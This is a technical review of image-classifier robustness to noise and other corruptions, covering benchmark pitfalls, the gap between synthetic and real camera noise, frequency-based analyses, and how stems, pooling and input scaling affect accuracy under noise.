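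Even an average over ten corruptions can be misleading. One of the new corruptions adds dark dots and looks much like impulse noise, and the researchers suspect that their similarity measure failed there. Without it and the checkerboard corruption, the error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, so nearly all of the two methods' remaining advantage came from those two corruptions. Simpler changes can expose a similar weakness. In the test by Laugros and colleagues, DeepAugment, like ANT, did worse than a standard ResNet-50 when a plain square covered part of the image, and a plain border had the same effect.

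Recent methods can still improve results on one set of corruptions but not another. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that finds filters in the network whose output stays stable when the image is corrupted, and replaces less stable filters with flipped or shuffled copies of the stable ones. They added it to four networks with ordinary training and to four existing training methods. It lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, it lowered the mCE in four cases and raised it slightly in the other four. With AugMix, for example, the mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar.

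Mintun and colleagues suggest developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a separate, dissimilar set. ImageNet-C-bar has been available since 2021, so people who design robustness methods are now familiar with it. A tester who wants unfamiliar noises can write two or three new ones and run them once, after all other decisions are final.

### The dispute over real images

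In 2020, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Its real images were unaltered photographs and video frames from other collections, including ImageNetV2, which researchers gathered by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set.

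More accurate models tend to do better on any new collection, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its clean accuracy *a*₀. If *a*′ is a model's actual accuracy on the new images, its effective robustness is

$$\rho=a'-\beta(a_0).$$

Suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 68% on the new collection. A model with the same clean accuracy that scores 70% there has an effective robustness of 2 points.

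Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variation. Taori and colleagues concluded that an average over many synthetic corruptions poorly predicts performance on natural images. They did not rule out that single corruptions might predict it better, and found that brightness and Gaussian blur did somewhat better than most.

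*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared errors on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr with errors on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. The table shows four of its nine versions of ResNet-50.

| Training | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
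| With AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

The nine versions ranked in almost the same order on synthetic and real blur. The only two pairs that swapped places were 0.2 points apart on the real photographs, well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. But the best method removed 20 points of error on synthetic blur and only 7 on real blur, so the synthetic test predicted the order of the models much better than the size of the improvement.

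The same study found cases where augmentation failed. The error of a shopfront classifier trained on North American images rose from 27.2% to 56.7% when it was tested on French ones. AugMix reduced this only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment made it worse. French shopfronts differ in architecture, which has little to do with image quality.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as a real image. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs of other objects, and there is little reason to expect training on grain or blur to help a network recognise them. There was also little effective robustness to predict on ImageNetV2, where the highest value among the more accurate models was only about 2 points. The two groups found much the same thing when the real images did differ in texture. Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with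 AugMix on a collection of paintings, toys and other depictions of ImageNet objects. Mintun and colleagues' explanation, that synthetic results carry over when the synthetic and real changes look alike, is plausible. The blur experiment is the more relevant of the two to noise, but it contains no noisy photographs.

### Newer tests with bad weather and real cameras

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studied models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. It compared their scores under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the average synthetic score and the score on real images was 0.759.

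This is much higher than the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues, but the two figures are not comparable because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. Models that are better in general do well on both sets, which raises the correlation. The results for individual conditions also suggest that resemblance between the synthetic and real conditions doesn't explain the correlations. Synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did (0.349). The weakest correlation, 0.270, was between added brightness and night, as might be expected, since one makes images lighter and the other darker.

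The closest thing to a test on real noise uses an actual camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of the screen. They varied the room lights, shutter speed, aperture and ISO, a setting that amplifies the sensor's signal and makes noise more visible. The correct labels were known from the original photographs.

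Some results differ greatly between networks with similar clean accuracy. The next table compares four networks on the original photographs and on pictures taken with automatic camera settings.

| Network | Original photographs | Automatic camera settings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6% | 41.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% |

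The four networks are within 2 points of each other on the originals but 30 points apart on the new pictures. Models with similar accuracy can therefore also differ widely on images without artificial noise.

The same study shows that higher accuracy on synthetic corruptions doesn't always carry over to the camera pictures. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with simple colour changes, then added AugMix and DeepAugment. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the camera pictures fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. In another comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 61.4% on the camera pictures, compared with 50.2% for a plain one. Baek and colleagues list the higher-scoring network as also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which may explain some or all of its lead.

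The camera pictures test more than noise. Many are too dark or too bright, and some no longer show the object. A glowing screen also reflects light differently from a solid object. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a later version of the collection that uses printed photographs under six kinds of lighting.

### How camera noise differs from simulated noise

The standard noise formulas change each pixel independently. Noise from a camera's sensor is similar, but before saving the image, the camera fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, smooths away grain, adjusts brightness and compresses the file. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) explains that these steps can distort the original noise so much that the usual formulas no longer describe the final picture. *Natural Image Noise Dataset* (2019) adds that high ISO settings may also distort colours and destroy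 detail. A network that stays accurate under independent noise may therefore still fail on the soft, coloured blotches in real photos.

Real and synthetic noise also differ in strength. In the real images used for the robot study, the remaining noise had a standard deviation of less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 20 steps, at least 40 times as much. Pictures taken in poor light contain more noise than those images, but a tester should measure the actual device's noise before deciding that severity 3 is realistic. The tester can get a reasonable estimate by photographing a plain grey card several times and calculating how much each pixel varies.

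Simulation works better when it follows the physics of a particular device. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023) simulated the noise of a medical CT scanner at a low radiation dose and compared it with noise from real scans. The average, the spread and two measures of the distribution's shape agreed to within 2%. The simulated noise also varied across the body much as the real noise did. When simulated and real noise agree this closely, models are likely to respond similarly to both, though only a test on real scans can confirm it.

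The best test of real noise uses pictures of the same scenes at low and high ISO. *Natural Image Noise Dataset* provides about six aligned pictures per scene, though it is meant for training noise-removal software. Anyone with a tripod can make a labelled set in the same way. Because the scene stays the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the camera settings, and the tester can compare how the models rank on these pictures with how they rank under synthetic noise.

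### The claims each check supports

Suppose network A stays accurate under Gaussian noise and network B does not. The conclusions a tester can draw depend on whether this difference also appears in other training runs, under other kinds of noise, and on real images.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One run of each network, usual noises | This copy of A handles these noises, at these strengths, better than this copy of B. |
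| Several runs of each network | Training A in this way usually gives a model that handles these noises better than B. |
| New noises unlike those used in development | A's lead is not limited to noises its developers had prepared for. It may still fail on others. |
| Labelled pictures from the intended device | A is the better choice for this device under the conditions in the pictures. |

The checks a tester needs depend on how the result will be used. A company that will install one trained network in one model of scanner can skip retraining and should focus on real scans. A researcher who claims that one architecture is more robust than another needs several training runs of each, and learns less from pictures taken with a single camera.

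## Tracing failures to the image frequencies a model uses

Random noise covers an image in fine grain, while fog and low contrast mainly change its broad areas of light and dark. A network that relies on fine detail might therefore fail under noise but stay accurate in fog, and one that relies on broad shapes might do the opposite. Researchers test this idea by splitting images into spatial frequencies. The idea explains many of the differences between models, but one direct test gave the opposite of the expected result.

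### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. If vertical stripes fade smoothly from dark to light and back twice across the image, their frequency is 2 cycles. In an image 32 pixels wide, the highest possible frequency is 16 cycles, where neighbouring columns alternate between dark and light. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and printed text contain many high ones.

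Any image is a sum of such wave patterns, running in different directions. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. For an image *x* of *n* × *n* pixels, the amount of the pattern with *u* cycles in one direction and *v* in the other is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a,b}x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/n}.$$

The squared size |*F*(*u*,*v*)|² is the pattern's energy. The energies of all the patterns add up to the sum of the squared pixel values.

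Photographs hold most of their energy in low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, so before clipping it adds the same expected energy, σ², to every frequency. This noise hardly affects the strong low-frequency patterns but can obscure the weak high-frequency ones.

A loss of contrast works differently. If an image keeps a share *q* of its contrast around its average brightness *m*, the change is

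$$\tilde{x}-x=-(1-q)(x-m).$$

This is a fainter, inverted copy of the image, so its energy is also mostly in low frequencies, as is fog's.

To put a number on this, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, calculated the share of a corruption's energy that lies in high frequencies:

$$h=\frac{\|H(\tilde{x}-x)\|^2}{\|\tilde{x}-x\|^2}.$$

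Here *H* is a high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, and the double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of squared values. On the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the filter kept a square of 27 × 27 frequencies out of 32 × 32. Unclipped Gaussian noise therefore has an *h* of about 71%, while fog and contrast changes have a much lower *h*. Because the cut-off is square, the filter keeps only patterns with at least three cycles in both directions, so fine stripes that are exactly horizontal or vertical don't count as high-frequency. A circular cut-off would avoid this.

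### How to make a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows which frequencies cause a model to make errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed size *v* for the disturbance.
2. For one frequency, build a wave pattern *U* with a norm of 1.
3. Add the pattern to every test image, separately in each colour channel and with a random sign *r* of +1 or −1, so that *x̃* = *x* + *rvU*. Record the model's error rate.
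4. Repeat this for the other frequencies, and plot each error rate as a colour, with the lowest frequencies in the centre of the map.

Yin and colleagues used waves of size 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. Dividing by the image width gives the typical change per pixel value, 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for ImageNet. The ImageNet waves are slightly weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08), yet some of them pushed accuracy below 30%. Gaussian noise spreads its energy over all frequencies and does less harm. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 45% accuracy over the five severities of Gaussian noise, all stronger than the waves.

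A tester should pick a size at which only some waves raise the error rate. At size 40, error on ImageNet was at least 95% over a large area of the map, which hides any differences within that area.

The maps can also take a lot of computation. The main ImageNet maps cover the central 63 × 63 frequencies and use all 50,000 test images, which takes about 100 million predictions even if the tester skips mirror-image duplicates of frequencies. These maps stop at waves about seven pixels long, and 92% of the energy of Gaussian noise is at frequencies they leave out. Anyone investigating a failure under pixel noise should include those higher frequencies and use fewer images to save time.

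### What noise training gains and loses

Yin and colleagues made heat maps for networks that had the same design but were trained differently. With ordinary training, waves of nearly every frequency caused many errors, and only the very lowest were harmless. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 networks far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. Under random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

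Results on CIFAR-10-C follow the same pattern. Each corruption figure in the table is the average accuracy over five severities. For two of the networks, a filter removed some frequencies from every image in training and testing.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
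| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low frequencies only | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| Lowest frequencies removed | 93.8% | 53.7% | 64.5% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

The losses are largest at the strongest settings. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) first reported the trade-off. On the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.66% to 55.29% with adversarial training and to 19.36% with Gaussian augmentation.

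The apparent size of the trade-off depends partly on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The adversarially trained network averaged 77.0% under contrast changes in both papers. The ordinary networks had the same design but averaged 92.2% in one paper and 82.3% in the other, so the loss was 15 points in the first comparison and 5 in the second. In the second comparison, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9 points, more than it lowered accuracy under contrast changes. The damage from Gaussian augmentation is too large to be explained by differences between ordinary networks.

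Results on ImageNet also support the frequency explanation. Gaussian augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%. Removing a thin slice of the lowest frequencies, including average brightness, instead raised accuracy in fog to 64.6% and lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise to 39.8%.

Testing on JPEG files can hide the trade-off. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compared ImageNet-C's official JPEG files with the same corruptions applied directly in memory, using another convolutional network, Inception v3. In memory, noise training lowered average accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. On the JPEG files, the two versions of the network were nearly equal, at 52.4% and 52.3%, probably because compression adds fine artefacts that hurt the ordinary network more. Applying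 fog and contrast changes in memory is therefore a better way to measure the side effects of noise training.

The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment, which trains models on varied combinations of simple edits, improved accuracy in every column of the table, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast edits.

### Why training on fog-like noise made fog worse

If frequency content were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should help against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise with the same energy at each frequency as the fog corruption typically adds. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with this noise and tested it on images with the fog corruption itself.

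| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.06% | 90.90% |
| 2 | 94.84% | 87.26% |
| 3 | 93.95% | 81.20% |
| 4 | 90.72% | 71.75% |
| 5 | 74.29% | 46.26% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and by 28 points at the strongest, even though the network's heat map showed that it had become more robust to single low-frequency waves.

One reason may be that most of the useful information in photographs is in low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones.

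A second reason is that energy alone doesn't determine what a corruption looks like. Two images can have the same energy at every frequency but look nothing alike, because their waves line up differently. The usual fog code adds a pale haze and then scales down all the pixel values, which lowers the picture's contrast. Fog noise adds random light and dark blotches to the picture but leaves its contrast intact.

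Fog also lowers contrast, which weakens every frequency by the same proportion, so it is not purely a low-frequency corruption. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) plotted fog's energy on a logarithmic scale and found high-frequency energy that was invisible in the original figure. Lower contrast would produce this energy.

That suggests another explanation for why noise-trained networks do badly at low contrast. Most faint variation in a noisy image is meaningless, so a network trained on such images may learn to ignore it. At low contrast, all variation is faint, whatever its frequency. A tester could compare the two explanations by reducing the contrast of only the low frequencies, then of only the high ones.

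Ignoring high frequencies explains only part of the protection that noise training gives. The low-frequency filter in the CIFAR-10-C table keeps 225 of 1,024 frequencies, so it removes 78% of the energy of independent pixel noise. But it raised accuracy under shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for Gaussian augmentation.

### Other ways to measure frequency sensitivity

A heat map requires a separate test for every frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proposed a faster measure based on the gradient, which describes how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They take the Fourier transform *G* of the gradient and calculate the share of its energy at each distance *k* from the centre:

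$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|G(u,v)|^2}.$$

Here *r*(*u*,*v*) is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The tester needs only one gradient per image and averages the results over, say, 1,000 images. The measure describes only tiny changes, and strong noise may affect a model differently. It also gives only proportions, so a very fragile model and a very robust one can have the same profile.

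The frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend heavily on its training images. By this measure, ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also used the measure during training, by penalizing sensitivity to unwanted frequencies. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on 25 ImageNet classes, with fog and contrast at severity 2. For the last column, the researchers removed every pattern above 20 cycles from the images.

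| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 54.3% |
| Penalty on middle and high frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 67.8% |

The last figure comes from a version trained with a weaker penalty. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple frequency account. The penalty pushed the network towards low frequencies, but the network became more accurate in fog and at low contrast. Gaussian noise training is supposed to make a network rely on low frequencies, but it lowered accuracy on images that contained only those frequencies. So although noise training harms performance in fog and at low contrast, a preference for low frequencies is probably not the main cause.

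Researchers can also measure which frequencies a model uses by removing some from the images and testing how well it still classifies them. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, did this for 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. They defined low-frequency bias as accuracy on images with only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies, divided by clean accuracy. Across the 48 networks, this bias had no meaningful correlation with average robustness. Some ability to use high frequencies was associated with better robustness, but only up to a point. However, their robustness score averages ImageNet-C with two other datasets, so gains under noise and losses in fog may have cancelled out.

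Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used an algorithm to find the frequencies a network needs. The algorithm learned a multiplier for each frequency and pushed as many as possible to zero while keeping the network's loss unchanged. Adversarial training and training on images of varying scale both shifted the important frequencies downwards, but training on rotated images shifted them upwards. The experiment used one small network design and five ImageNet classes, so it adds only modestly to the evidence.

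### Transformers and large pretrained models

The pattern found in ordinary convolutional networks holds only partly for transformers. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) added random noise from one narrow band of frequencies at a time. A ResNet did worst under high-frequency noise, while a vision transformer did worst under low-frequency noise. They attribute this to self-attention, the transformer's weighted mixing of patches, which tends to smooth out fine variation. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) supports this with a mathematical argument that the other parts of a transformer block can slow the smoothing but not reverse it.

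Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, found a vision transformer that was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used differently trained networks, and one measured the effect of actual noise while the other measured gradients. According to *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), Swin and two other newer transformers also recognise high-frequency content better than the original vision transformer.

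More recent work has not settled the matter. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) agrees with Park and Kim, at least for adversarial changes. It found that the middle and high frequencies of these changes caused the errors in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies caused them in transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its counterpart trained on CIFAR-10, so the training images seem to affect which frequencies a model uses in transformers too.

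CLIP models of the same family can differ in which image frequencies they are most sensitive to. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, gradually replaced one band of frequencies in an image with the same band from another image and measured how much the model's output changed. They divided the sensitivity to low frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones. After fine-tuning, the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. ResNet-50 was more sensitive to low frequencies and ResNet-101 to high ones, so a tester can't infer a model's frequency sensitivity from its architecture.

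The trade-off between noise and fog can disappear in transformers. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision transformers with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Adding Gaussian noise to one square patch of each training image raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy in fog and at low contrast also rose, by about 2 points each. The rest of each image stayed clean, so the network could probably still learn to use fine detail. In a separate experiment, starting the training on low-resolution images raised accuracy at low contrast from 51.5% to 55.2% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 32.1% to 29.6%. These results come from single, small training runs and don't describe the released DINOv2 models.

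There is still little evidence about large models that take both images and text. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well two InternVL3 models detect patterns of different frequencies, then added equally strong noise at each frequency. Both models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies they detected best. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), removing either high or low frequencies changed such models' answers, and their preference for the original answer weakened gradually before the answer changed. Frequency tests can therefore reveal weaknesses in these models too, but the weak frequencies may differ from those of an ordinary ResNet.

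The task also matters. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) removed high frequencies from the internal features of three networks that outline objects in medical images. Performance dropped sharply for all three on one dataset but far less on another. A heat map made on ImageNet photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how the same design behaves on medical scans or handwriting, so a tester should make a new one with images from the intended task.

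## Tracing failures to the first layers, pooling and input scaling

A heat map shows which frequencies make a model fail, but not which part of the model causes the failure. Noise first passes through pixel scaling, then the stem and, in many networks, a pooling layer that shrinks the image. A tester can estimate how much each step changes the noise's strength. Deeper in the network, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, which can be wrong for noisy images.

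### The search for robust designs

Kim and colleagues looked for design choices that protect a model from Gaussian noise. They first used their ranking of 1,174 pretrained models to compare versions that differed in one respect. They then trained ResNets from scratch on five smaller collections of photographs (pets, aircraft, birds, cars and assorted objects), changing one part at a time. They added noise only in testing, with σ between 0.1 and 0.22. Each result is the average of five runs.

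The study reports that models were more robust to noise if they used larger filters in the stem, smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, or supervised training on labelled photographs instead of CLIP's training on captions. The evidence is stronger for some of these four patterns than for others, partly because the comparisons of pretrained models rely on changes in rank.

### How a smoothing stem removes noise

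A filter multiplies each pixel under it by a weight *h*<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results. If every pixel carries independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the filter's output has variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_i h_i^2.$$

A filter that averages a square of *k* × *k* pixels has *k*² weights of 1/*k*² each, so the output variance is

$$\sigma^2\cdot k^2\cdot\frac{1}{k^4}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}.$$

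Doubling the width therefore cuts the noise energy to a quarter. Other smoothing filters follow approximately the same rule, because a filter *k* pixels wide passes roughly the lowest 1/*k* of the frequencies in each direction, and so about 1/*k*² of the energy of independent noise.

The rule doesn't cover edge-detecting filters. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour has weights of +1 and −1, so it doubles the noise variance. A stem can also preserve noise by preserving all the information in its input. In a vision transformer, each stem filter covers one patch, and a 16×16-pixel patch in three colours contains 768 numbers. ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, turns them into 768 features, so its stem need not discard anything. With 32×32-pixel patches, it must compress 3,072 numbers into 768 features, which can remove useful detail as well as noise.

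### Larger patches did not give higher accuracy under noise

The table shows five versions of ViT-Base with 224-pixel inputs. The first two were trained only on ImageNet, and the other three were trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset.

| Training | Patch width | Clean | Noisy | Loss in points | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.9 | 375 |
| ImageNet | 32 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 16.5 | 506 |
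| ImageNet-21K first | 8 | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | 27 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 16 | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | 65 |
| ImageNet-21K first | 32 | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | 327 |

The first two models are the pair whose rank changes were misleading, because they lost almost the same amount of accuracy. In the second group, the models with larger patches again gained more places, even though they lost more accuracy. The paper's main comparison contains seven pairs of transformers with 16- and 32-pixel patches. The 16-pixel version was more accurate under noise in all seven pairs, and the average loss was 18.6 points for the 16-pixel versions and 19.3 for the 32-pixel ones. Kim and colleagues recommend the model in the last row as an example of a robust design, but both related models with smaller patches were more accurate with and without noise.

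The ResNet experiments are better evidence for the claim about stem filters. Retraining ResNet-50 with wider stem filters tended to raise its accuracy under noise. Wider stem filters are therefore worth trying in a new convolutional network, but patch size is a poor guide for choosing among pretrained transformers.

Both kinds of evidence support the claim about input size well. In all twelve pairs of pretrained transformers that differ only in input size, the version with larger inputs lost more accuracy when noise was added. In nine of the pairs, it was also less accurate under noise. One ViT-Base scored 60.9% under noise with 224-pixel inputs and 54.9% with 384-pixel inputs, although its clean accuracy was higher with the larger inputs.

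Kim and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of pixels when software shrinks an image. Reducing the width from 384 to 224 pixels, a factor of 1.71, leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel. But if a tester adds noise of the same σ after resizing, both models receive equally noisy pixels, so averaging can't explain any difference between them. One possibility is that each patch of a larger input covers a smaller, more uniform piece of the object and so contains less signal for the same noise.

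### Average pooling and max pooling

A pooling layer replaces a small window of values with a single value. Average pooling takes their mean. If the window holds *n* values with independent, zero-mean noise of variance σ², the noise in the mean has variance σ²/*n* and no bias.

Max pooling takes the largest value, which tends to be one that the noise has pushed up. Let *S*<sub>i</sub> be the clean values and ε<sub>i</sub> the noise, and let *S*<sub>1</sub> be the largest clean value. The maximum of the noisy values is at least *S*<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub>, and ε<sub>1</sub> averages zero, so

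$$E\big[\max_i(S_i+\varepsilon_i)\big]\ \ge\ \max_i S_i.$$

The bias of max pooling is largest when the clean values are equal, as on a plain background. For nine equal values and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is too high by 1.49 on average and has a mean squared error of 2.56, compared with 0.11 for average pooling. If one clean value is far above the rest, max pooling returns that value plus its noise, and the bias disappears.

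ResNet-50 normally has a max pooling layer after its stem. Kim and colleagues replaced it with average pooling or with nearest-neighbour pooling, which always takes the value at one fixed position. The table gives accuracy on noisy test images.

| Images | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Assorted objects | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
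| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

The difference for birds is smaller than the variation between runs, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other ResNets, average pooling beat max pooling in all 15 comparisons. Better accuracy in general doesn't explain the gains, because in ResNet-50-D, a variant with a different stem, average pooling raised accuracy on noisy aircraft from 31.5% to 44.8% but on clean ones only from 68.8% to 69.6%.

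The upward bias of max pooling probably matters less than the derivation suggests. Nearest-neighbour pooling has no such bias, yet max pooling beat it in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The benefit seems to come from averaging, and it should be smaller than the formula's factor of *n* because neighbouring stem outputs share many input pixels, so their noise is not independent.

The number of filters in a network's stem, which is not among the four patterns, may matter more than pooling in later layers. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet variants that shrink the image in different ways in their later layers, and attribute the differences mainly to pooling. On noisy aircraft, ResNet-D, which averages as it shrinks the image, scored 30.4%, and ResNet-C, which does not average, scored 26.1%. ResNet-S shrinks the image in the same way as ResNet-C but has twice as many stem filters, and it scored only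 5.5%. The gap between S and C was larger than the gap between C and D on four of the five collections. The study does not explain why the number of stem filters would have this effect.

### Input scaling and the weakness of CLIP models

Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts a constant *c* from each colour channel and divides by another constant *s*:

$$z=\frac{x-c}{s}.$$

Dividing the input by *s* turns noise with standard deviation σ into noise with standard deviation σ/*s*. Many supervised vision transformers use *s* = 0.5, while CLIP models use about 0.27. A noise standard deviation of 0.1 therefore becomes 0.2 in those supervised models and up to 0.38 in CLIP models, 1.91 times as much. Kim and colleagues consider this the main reason CLIP transformers fell in their ranking while supervised ones rose.

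Division by *s* enlarges the image's own variation by the same factor, however, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The weights of the first layer can also cancel the scaling exactly. Suppose that layer computes *Wz* + *b*. For new constants *c*′ and *s*′, the weights and offset

$$W'=\frac{s'}{s}\,W,\qquad b'=b+\frac{W(c'-c)}{s}$$

give the same output for every image, noisy or clean. The factor of 1.91 comes from an upper limit on how far the output can move, calculated as if the rest of the network stayed the same. It doesn't show that a trained network with a smaller *s* is more sensitive.

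The pretrained models also show little sign of being especially vulnerable to noise. Four CLIP versions of ViT-Base lost between 14.9 and 18.2 points under noise, and four supervised versions lost between 10.6 and 20.9. The CLIP versions started near the top of the ranking, so they had more places to lose.

The main evidence for the scaling explanation comes from fine-tuning the same pretrained weights on pet photographs with each set of constants, then testing the resulting models with and without noise.

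| Pretrained weights | Clean, CLIP constants | Noisy, CLIP constants | Clean, *s* = 0.5 | Noisy, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 90.5% | 54.0% | 92.8% | 75.6% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's original | 91.9% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 93.4% | 72.7% | 93.3% | 75.2% |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 94.9% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K | 95.2% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 92.6% |

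Changing the constants improved results a lot with the CLIP weights but changed them by a point or less with the supervised weights. The supervised models didn't do badly with CLIP's constants, so a small *s* doesn't seem harmful in itself. The masked autoencoder, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, was about as fragile as OpenAI's CLIP model, so the weakness isn't specific to CLIP.

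Part of the gain may come from better fine-tuning. On aircraft, the new constants raised the LAION-2B model's accuracy under noise from 38.5% to 55.0%, but they also raised its clean accuracy from 58.4% to 68.9%. A fairer test would change the constants, rescale the first layer to compensate, and then fine-tune. The model's outputs would be the same as before when fine-tuning began, so any remaining gain would come from how scaling affects training.

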